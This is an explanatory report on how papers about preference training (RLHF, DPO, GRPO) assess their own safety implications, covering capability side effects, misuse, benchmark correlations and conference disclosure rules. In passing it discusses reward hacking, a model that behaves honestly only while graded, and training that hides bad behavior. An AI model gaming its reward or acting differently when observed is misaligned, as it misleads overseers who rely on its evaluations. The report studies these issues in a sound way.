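# How papers on AI alignment techniques assess their own safety implications

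## What preference training is and where papers discuss their own effects

Preference training is any method that adjusts an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer. Companies use it to turn a language model, which has learned only to predict the next word of a text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls it the dominant approach to aligning large language models with human intent. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came later, and each removes a part of RLHF.

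Researchers often present preference training as work on alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people want. But preference training may also make a model more capable in general, and it works for whatever preferences the trainers supply. These researchers therefore have risks of their own to report. In this report, "self-assessment" means anything they write about the risks and limits of their work, anywhere in the paper.

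### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and then giving it a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from the environment, like the score in a video game. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had a person compare pairs of short clips of the program's behavior. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first had about 40 contractors write example answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, then used the resulting model as the starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

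The first step is to collect comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

Next, the researchers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r$. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

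$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs.

Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a news story. Answer A is accurate, while answer B reads well but adds a quotation that isn't in the story. A rater picks A. If the reward model scores A at 1.6 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1.1, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 75%, and the loss is 0.29. If the rater had picked B, the loss would be 1.39 and training would push the two scores hard in the opposite direction. Scores of 101.6 and 100.5 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the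 gap. A high reward therefore means only that an answer is better than some alternative in the judgment of certain raters, and both answers may be bad.

In the last step the language model itself trains against these scores. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the two models' probabilities for possible answers have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Far from them, the language model can find text that scores well and reads badly, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

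Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every run with the bonus over-optimized and failed to beat the starting model, while training with the KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They ran each setting once, so the differences between model sizes may be partly noise.

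### DPO and GRPO

DPO does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form, and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model that maximizes it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share it, and because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model:

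$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$y_w$ is the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model gives it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset of pairs. The fraction $\rho(y)$ shows how much more likely an answer has become since training began.

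Suppose the starting model gives summary A from the earlier example a probability of 0.02 and summary B 0.04. Real probabilities of whole answers are much smaller, but only their ratios matter. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the model gives A 0.03 and B 0.02, so the fractions are 1.5 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the difference of their logarithms is 1.1. The reward model produced the same gap earlier, so the loss is again 0.29.

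With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift gives a predicted preference of only 53%. To reach 75%, A's fraction would have to be about 59,000 times B's instead of three times. Small changes in the probability of each word multiply over a long answer, so they can produce a ratio that large. A small $\beta$ therefore moves the model further from its starting point. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

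The loss contains no term for accuracy or harm. If the dataset listed B as the winner, the same code would train a model to invent quotations.

GRPO still uses reinforcement learning but needs fewer computing resources. The algorithm in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaces that network's estimate with a comparison among several sampled answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a math problem is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones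 less likely, within limits on the size of each step and with a KL penalty as before.

The scores can come from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used rules for reasoning tasks. A program checked the final answer against the known solution or ran the code against test cases, so no person had to compare responses. The team avoided reward models at this stage because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs that used them. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

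Later in the process, the team returned to preferences, adding reward models for general requests to make the final DeepSeek-R1 helpful and harmless. For helpfulness, another DeepSeek model, not people, judged the 66,000 pairs. The team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. GRPO was thus used both to raise mathematics scores and to discourage harmful answers, so a paper's use of it does not show whether the paper is safety work.

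### Three aims under one word

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" is a placeholder term that nearly everyone supports but few define in the same way. They found that some papers use it to mean aligning models with people's standards, wants, motives, intents, goals or values, while others use it to mean preventing suffering or human extinction. Readers of papers on preference training need to distinguish three of the aims behind the word.

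One aim of preference training is to make models follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models to act on the user's intention and measured success mainly by how often contractors preferred the output. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

Another goal is to avoid harmful output, such as abuse or dangerous advice. This can conflict with following instructions, because some users ask for harmful things. The InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The resulting model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Because it followed instructions better than GPT-3, it also wrote more toxic text when a prompt asked for it.

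The remaining aim is to keep a capable system from pursuing goals its makers did not intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "alignment" in this sense, for research on hazards such as power-seeking, dishonesty and dangerous goals.

A paper can report strong results on instruction following and offer no evidence about unintended goals, because raters judge answers, and both the Bradley-Terry loss and the DPO loss use only answers and their probabilities. A system that always summarizes honestly and one that does so only while being graded would produce the same text on the graded prompts, so they would earn the same reward and win the same share of comparisons.

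Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged part of this, writing that a disadvantage of working on current models was that they were "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They added that several proposals for aligning such systems build on RLHF. A paper about summarization with a small model has no data on these problems and can reasonably leave them out. The omission becomes a problem when the word "alignment" leads readers to assume that a result about one aim applies to another.

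### Where authors write about their own effects

Self-assessment is scattered over several kinds of text, which have different purposes and readers.

| Text | What it is for | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Possible consequences of the work for society | Reviewers, then anyone who opens the published paper |
| Limitations section | Where the method or the evidence falls short, with or without mention of harm | Reviewers, and researchers who want to build on the method |
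| Ethics statement | Treatment of participants and data, and sometimes foreseeable harms | Reviewers, and ethics reviewers if someone flags the paper |
| Paper checklist | Set questions that prompt authors to reflect on their research practice | Reviewers, as an aid to judging the paper |
| X-Risk Sheet | Effects of a safety paper on catastrophic risk and on general capabilities | Safety researchers and others who weigh the paper's contribution |
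| System card | A laboratory's account of the tests and safeguards for a model it releases | Customers, regulators, journalists and outside researchers |

Where a paper discusses its effects can affect whether reviewers read the discussion. NeurIPS (2026), the largest machine learning conference that uses such a checklist, makes it mandatory but lets authors discuss harms anywhere from the introduction to the supplementary material. ICML, another leading conference, lets reviewers decide whether to read an appendix, so they may never see a candid paragraph on misuse on page 30. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language technology, expects a section titled "Limitations" and excludes it from the page count, so authors can be candid there without losing space for the rest of the paper.

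Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet for safety research. Most of its 15 questions concern long-term effects on advanced AI and the balance between safety and capability. In one, authors argue against their own work by naming a way it could hasten the dangers. Unlike all the other texts, a system card describes one model, as its developer trained and tested it. A method paper describes a technique that readers can apply to other models with other preferences, and even a thorough system card for a chatbot doesn't cover what other people might do with the training method behind it.

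### Four things a paper can disclose

The first kind of disclosure concerns technical failures, where a method does not do what its authors want. For example, a model trained to summarize the news might learn that raters like confident prose and pad its summaries with confident guesses. Gauthier and colleagues describe a severe case in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on answers from the current language model. The language model can exploit flaws in the reward model, and the resulting poor answers feed back into the data and reinforce the errors. Limitations sections suit such admissions well, and authors lose little by making them, since a known flaw is also a topic for the next paper.

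Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with a method that works. A propagandist could label slanted summaries as preferred and train a model on those labels, or instruct a well-trained model to write propaganda. Reducing technical failures does not protect against misuse, because a more reliable method also works better for the propagandist.

Preference training can make a model more capable in general, even when the model works as intended and no one misuses it. The summarizer, for example, gets better at reading and condensing all sorts of documents, for any purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such a side effect of safety work a capabilities externality. They regard its effect on safety as mixed, since a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Authors can easily overlook this side effect. The NeurIPS code of ethics lists eight areas of concern,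 from weapons and surveillance to the environment, but does not include gains in general capability.

People who rely on the results can become falsely confident that a system is safe. For example, if the summarizer passes its tests and its developer calls it aligned, a newspaper may stop checking its summaries against the stories. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety research could lead companies to release models sooner by making them overconfident. They answered that many companies at the time clearly had no credible safety effort to be overconfident about, but that the field should guard against this danger in future. To disclose this risk, authors have to state which of the three aims they tested and which they did not.

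## Whether preference training makes models more capable and easier to misuse

The evidence suggests that preference training improves a model's general ability and can serve harmful ends as well as good ones, although much of the evidence is indirect. If so, papers on preference training that don't discuss capability or misuse leave out some of its safety implications.

### Why preferences can reward ability

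Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 that training on people's preferences can make a model more intelligent in general, because "users prefer smarter models". Raters who compare two summaries, two pieces of code or two answers to a question tend to pick the more competent one, so training on their choices trains the model for competence. Companies that run search engines, recommender systems and translation software also use human feedback to improve their products.

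Making models more truthful can also make them more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty. Because accuracy is an ordinary capability, they advised researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on the other two. They also suggested training models on lasting values such as knowledge and friendship instead of preferences about tasks.

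Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated the problem with a diagram that has general capability on one axis and a safety metric on the other. Compared with Model A, the starting point, Model B scores higher only on the safety metric, while Model C scores higher on both. Suppose A is a summarizer that invents a quotation in 10 of every 100 summaries, and B and C each do so in 5. B is otherwise the same as A. C makes fewer errors because it understands text better, and it also writes better code and more persuasive advertisements. A paper that reported only the invented quotations would describe B and C identically. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard B as the clearer improvement, because C's extra intelligence could help or harm.

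They therefore asked safety researchers to report a method's effect on the safety goal together with its effect on some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They wrote of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but the two scores have no common unit, so dividing one by the other makes little sense. In their worked example, they instead plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. More accurate classifiers were generally better at it. A method adds safety if it lifts a model above this trend, since greater accuracy alone would only move the model along it.

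### Testing the argument across models

That plot concerned image classifiers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose coauthors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, extended the idea to chat models. The title refers to presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. They wanted to know whether popular safety benchmarks rank models differently from ordinary capability tests.

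They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put these in a benchmark matrix $B$, where $B_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. The weights form the first principal component, $PC_1$, and each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score:

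$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Among chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B Instruct 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat −7.56.

The last step was to compare the capabilities score with a safety benchmark by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

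$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of them are one place off, the sum of squares is 4, and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. An identical order would give 100%, and unrelated orders would give about zero.

Ren and colleagues tested two common measures of alignment with human preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another language model grades, correlated 78.7% with models' capability scores. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between answers from two anonymous models. Both correlations barely changed when the researchers replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used to train each model. By comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with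 one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers concluded that both alignment measures largely track capability, so a company could raise its scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on alignment.

The 67.5% is a somewhat low bar, because it compares single tests with each other, whereas 78.7% and 62.1% compare a test with a combination of twelve, which contains less noise. A capabilities score that captures 70.8% of the variation must correlate with a typical capability benchmark at about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 84%. That figure is a little high for this comparison, because each capability benchmark is part of the combination and because it is based on scores, whereas Spearman uses ranks. Still, it suggests that MT-Bench behaves almost like a capability test and that Chatbot Arena also measures a good deal else.

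Ren and colleagues also considered a common defence of alignment research, which holds that capability is what a system can do and alignment is how well people can direct it. They accepted that one can state this distinction, but found little evidence of it in the two benchmarks. If dangerous alignment failures do persist in very capable models, these benchmarks don't capture them.

None of this isolates the effect of a training method. Even if preference training added nothing to general ability, larger models would still write better answers and voters would still prefer them, so the correlation would be just as high. The developers with the most computing power may also have spent the most on preference data, which would raise their models in both rankings. Some of the best base models, which had no training as assistants, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. The study therefore supports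 the premise that people prefer smarter models, but it doesn't show how much smarter preference training makes a given model.

The numbers also come from older models, and later work has found less stable patterns. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The strength of the correlation between capability and misalignment fell from 0.45 among 21 models to 0.16 after the researchers added 19 newer ones, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the true value may not have changed. But models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another, so capability alone did not determine safety.

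*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks by how they rank models. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning, mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label did not. The researchers warned against blaming poor test design, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions. Whatever the cause, this complicates the proposal to report safety and capability side by side, because the safety result may depend on which test a researcher picks, while almost any standard capability test gives a similar ranking.

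### One model before and after training

Comparing a model with its own earlier version is a more direct check. Ouyang and colleagues did this after training GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors preferred even the small InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, and the gap was much wider at equal size. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

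This gain took little computing. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This matters to anyone worried about capabilities externalities, because it means that a safety technique was also the cheapest way to make a more useful product.

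However, the training at first lowered the model's scores on standard academic tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance caused by aligning the model. They reduced it by mixing in ordinary next-word training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed on the others.

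InstructGPT is therefore hard to place on the diagram of models A, B and C. It is certainly not model C by the academic tests, on which its scores mostly fell. But a customer would have noticed that it answered questions about code more reliably and followed instructions in French, although nearly all its training data was in English. It also made things up less often in tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the source text. It did so 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. This last change made the model both safer and more useful, so no choice of axes can separate the two gains.

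*DeepSeekMath* uses training that rewards ability itself. It applies GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve many mathematics problems. The training used only English questions from the GSM8K and MATH datasets.

| Test | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO | Type of question in GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, English) | 82.9% | 88.2% | Yes |
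| MATH (competition mathematics, English) | 46.8% | 51.7% | Yes |
| MGSM-zh (school mathematics, Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% | No |
| CMATH (school mathematics, Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% | No |

The Chinese results matter most here because they show that the improvement carried over to questions in a language the reinforcement learning did not use. But all four tests are mathematics, and the reward model was trained on whether answers were correct. The gain was the purpose of the training, so it is not an externality in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense. Like the DeepSeek-R1 results, it shows that GRPO can raise ability when the reward is for ability.

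### New ability or easier access to old ability

*DeepSeekMath* attributes its model's gain from GRPO to correct answers becoming more frequent among those the model could already produce, and not to "the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". The DeepSeek team had the model answer each question many times, before and after GRPO. GRPO raised the score under majority voting, where only the most frequent answer counts. It left the score about the same under pass@k, where a question counts as solved if any one of $k$ attempts is right.

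If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time usually fails on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves in many. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and drops the second to zero, average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

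In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Across mathematics, programming and questions about images, trained models solved more problems than their base models when the number of attempts per problem, $k$, was small. The base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$.

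Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions. They concluded that training had made models quicker to reach reasoning they could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, however, extended what a model could solve.

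Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, disagree, pointing out that small improvements multiply over a long chain of steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training lifts each step to 70%, the probability rises to $0.7^5$, or 17%. To test this, they invented algebra puzzles that no model could have seen, trained models only on single operations, then tested them on puzzles of two to five operations. Success on the longer puzzles closely followed the product of the success rates on single steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96, and some practically unsolvable problems became solvable. They also found that training for the best average result sometimes sacrificed particular skills.

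Much of this disagreement is about how many failed attempts show that a problem is beyond a model's capability. Wang and colleagues set the number at 128. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 about three times in four, but it would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, a number that Yue and colleagues consider realistic. Wang and colleagues would probably call the trained model's 17% a new capability, while Yue and colleagues would call it better access to an old one.

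Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what changes inside an answer, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a copy of a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they let the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models favored a different next token (a word or piece of a word), they inserted the trained model's choice. These insertions, at only about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the gain.

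The 4% of the text that the base model didn't write carried information it lacked. When the researchers made the base model use its own most probable token at those points, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The base model's 96% share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the ability was already there, because deciding when to check a result or change course takes up few words in a solution but may be a large part of the skill.

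The argument about origins matters less for the consequences than it first appears. All these teams agree that training raises the chance of a right answer on the first attempt. Someone who can run a thousand attempts and check them automatically may gain little from the training, or even do worse because of it. But such checks are rare outside mathematics and programming, and most people, whatever their intentions, use the first answer or one of the first few. The experiments used open models of up to 32 billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale used by the leading laboratories, or about training on human opinion.

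### Why the method works for any preferences

Misuse is the simpler half of the question. *DeepSeekMath* gives one formula that covers DPO, PPO, GRPO and plain imitation of examples. Each of them changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $o$ an answer of $|o|$ tokens, $o_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\mathcal{D}$ the source of the data. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make token $o_t$ more likely. The coefficient $GC$ sets the size and direction of that change, and in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how they calculate $GC$.

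Like the DPO loss, the formula doesn't depend on whether the preferences are kind, accurate or legal. The DeepSeek team observed that current methods rely fully on the reward signal. They raised this as a technical problem, because even a carefully annotated mathematics dataset contained about 20% wrong labels. The problem extends to malicious labels, since the algorithm has no way to detect those either.

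Preference training can do harm even when the preferences aren't malicious. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business customer that wants a model to keep users on its platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. A developer could collect comparisons for that goal as easily as for honest summaries.

Models can also be misused without further training, through harmful prompts. InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it. When asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and with no instruction either way the two were about equal. Training had made the model more responsive to instructions, whether harmful or benign.

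Developers can also use preference training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This makes misuse harder for people who use the model through the developer's service, but it doesn't stop people who train a model themselves, because they choose the preferences it learns.

### The dispute over RLHF's net effect

None of this settles whether research on preference training has done more harm than good. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Readers replied at length, and the exchange covers most of the arguments people still use.

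Christiano regards training on human evaluations as the simplest plausible route to alignment, and expects simple versions of it to fail eventually, for example because people can't judge the consequences of very complex actions. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought the approach too expensive to bother with, so they weren't interested in how it might later fail. He argues that making it work allowed others to study its failures in real systems. Several more ambitious proposals also build on it, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

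Debate and related methods turned out to need much stronger models than Christiano had expected. He thought they would start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and later estimated that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. His experience supports a broader view among alignment researchers that they can develop usable methods only on capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already responded to this view in 2022. They wrote that plenty of people work on capabilities, so safety researchers can leave that work to others and use stronger models when they arrive. Until then, they argued, there are enough neglected safety problems to study with existing models.

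Another argument in favor is that companies are more likely to adopt a safety measure that barely reduces performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list cheaper safety features among the ways to influence future systems, and Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax" technique for this reason. But if a method makes models more useful, companies will adopt it without being asked, and it will also speed up the industry. Only something like model B, which is safer but otherwise unchanged, avoids speeding up the industry, and companies have less commercial reason to want it.

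The sharpest disagreement was over how much RLHF had sped up AI development. Christiano thought the effect was very small. He argued that training on written examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had just released ChatGPT to enormous public interest, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

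Christiano replied that the chat format and free access explained most of the excitement, and that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. He saw only modest differences between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on examples and highly rated outputs and the other with RLHF. Another reader noted that the two might also have differed in other ways. The InstructGPT results offer a cleaner comparison and somewhat support Habryka's view. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version of the same size trained only on written examples. That figure doesn't measure how strongly they preferred it, so Christiano could still be right that the commercial difference was small.

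Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile replies made news in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. His example relied on guesses about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another commenter thought the training was simply poor. Habryka and Christiano also estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano said one to four weeks, and Habryka said eight to sixteen. Both estimates are informed guesses about the effect of a product, and estimating RLHF's share of that effect requires a further guess.

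Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who did it first achieved nothing, and if not, those researchers are responsible for the harm. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something earlier matters even if it would have happened eventually, as it does in most of science, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the overall effect negative. His reply is logically sound, but it also implies that bringing forward the capability gains mattered.

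Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people would have underestimated what AI could do for longer and progress would have come more abruptly once they found out. One reader answered that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush. This is partly a political disagreement about whether a slower start would have led governments and companies to be more careful or only to catch up faster.

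Others feared that RLHF hides problems, since it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that only looks fine. Some also thought it less safe than training models to imitate human text, because a model that pursues reward may move much further from what people write than one that imitates it. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He was less sure about the comparison with imitation, but suspected that the differences were small and said that only experiments could settle it.

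Christiano still asks researchers to justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure. He rejects "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and does not claim that work on RLHF is good for safety by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that projects need this kind of justification, though they differ from Christiano about the likely size of the side effects.

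## What conferences require and how they enforce it

Researchers publish much of their work on preference training at a few large conferences, whose organizers can therefore make them discuss its risks. Most organizers have rules for this, which they enforce strictly when a required text is missing but much more leniently when it is uninformative.

### From an impact statement to a checklist

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer review should require researchers to confront the negative effects of their work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues built on this proposal in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), arguing that researchers who foresee a harm can look for a technical remedy or change direction, and that policymakers get more time to respond. But they also warned that impact statements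 might be uninformative or misleading, and might give readers a false sense of security.

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad consequences. Authors of very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply. The section did not count toward the page limit.

Universities already had institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects before it starts and mostly consider direct harm to those subjects. NeurIPS asked authors about much wider effects, but only after they had finished the research. Prunkl and colleagues noted this difference in timing, which limits what any conference rule can achieve.

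Accounts of the 2020 rules differ on whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Prunkl and colleagues write that NeurIPS asked reviewers to check that the impact statement was adequate, but did not reject papers solely because of it. According to the call for papers, however, as Ofer quotes it in the LessWrong forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to…*, "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations", whatever its scientific quality. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), an organizer likewise said that papers with an ethics flag also needed a positive assessment from reviewers with expertise in ethics.

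These accounts are compatible because NeurIPS could reject a paper for what its research did or might lead to, but not merely for a poor statement about that research.

The conference used this power in its first year. Reviewers could flag any submission, and 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. Because the advisers saw only technically strong papers, ethical concerns probably decided the four rejections. The conditional acceptances also show that a weak impact statement could delay a paper's acceptance, even if it could not cause a rejection by itself.

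In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory broader impacts statement with a paper checklist. By 2023 authors had to state whether they had discussed potential negative impacts "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to Jessica's post on a statistics blog, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. They could answer yes, no or not applicable, with an explanation, so they no longer had to write about consequences.

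### The NeurIPS checklist today

NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack the checklist, meaning it rejects them without sending them to reviewers. The current checklist has 16 questions, each with guidelines for answering. The questions on limitations, broader impacts and safeguards matter most for self-assessment. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026), a study of DPO and related methods, includes a completed copy.

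Authors state whether the paper discusses its limitations. "No" means that the paper has limitations but doesn't discuss them, and "not applicable" means that it has none. The guidelines suggest covering strong assumptions, narrow testing, how much computing the method needs and, where relevant, privacy and fairness. The list doesn't include misuse. The guidelines also state that reviewers are instructed not to penalize honesty about limitations.

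The question on broader impacts is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" should explain why. Under the guidelines, they should also consider harms from technology that works correctly, technology that gives wrong results, and misuse. These categories cover some risks of preference training but again omit gains in general capability.

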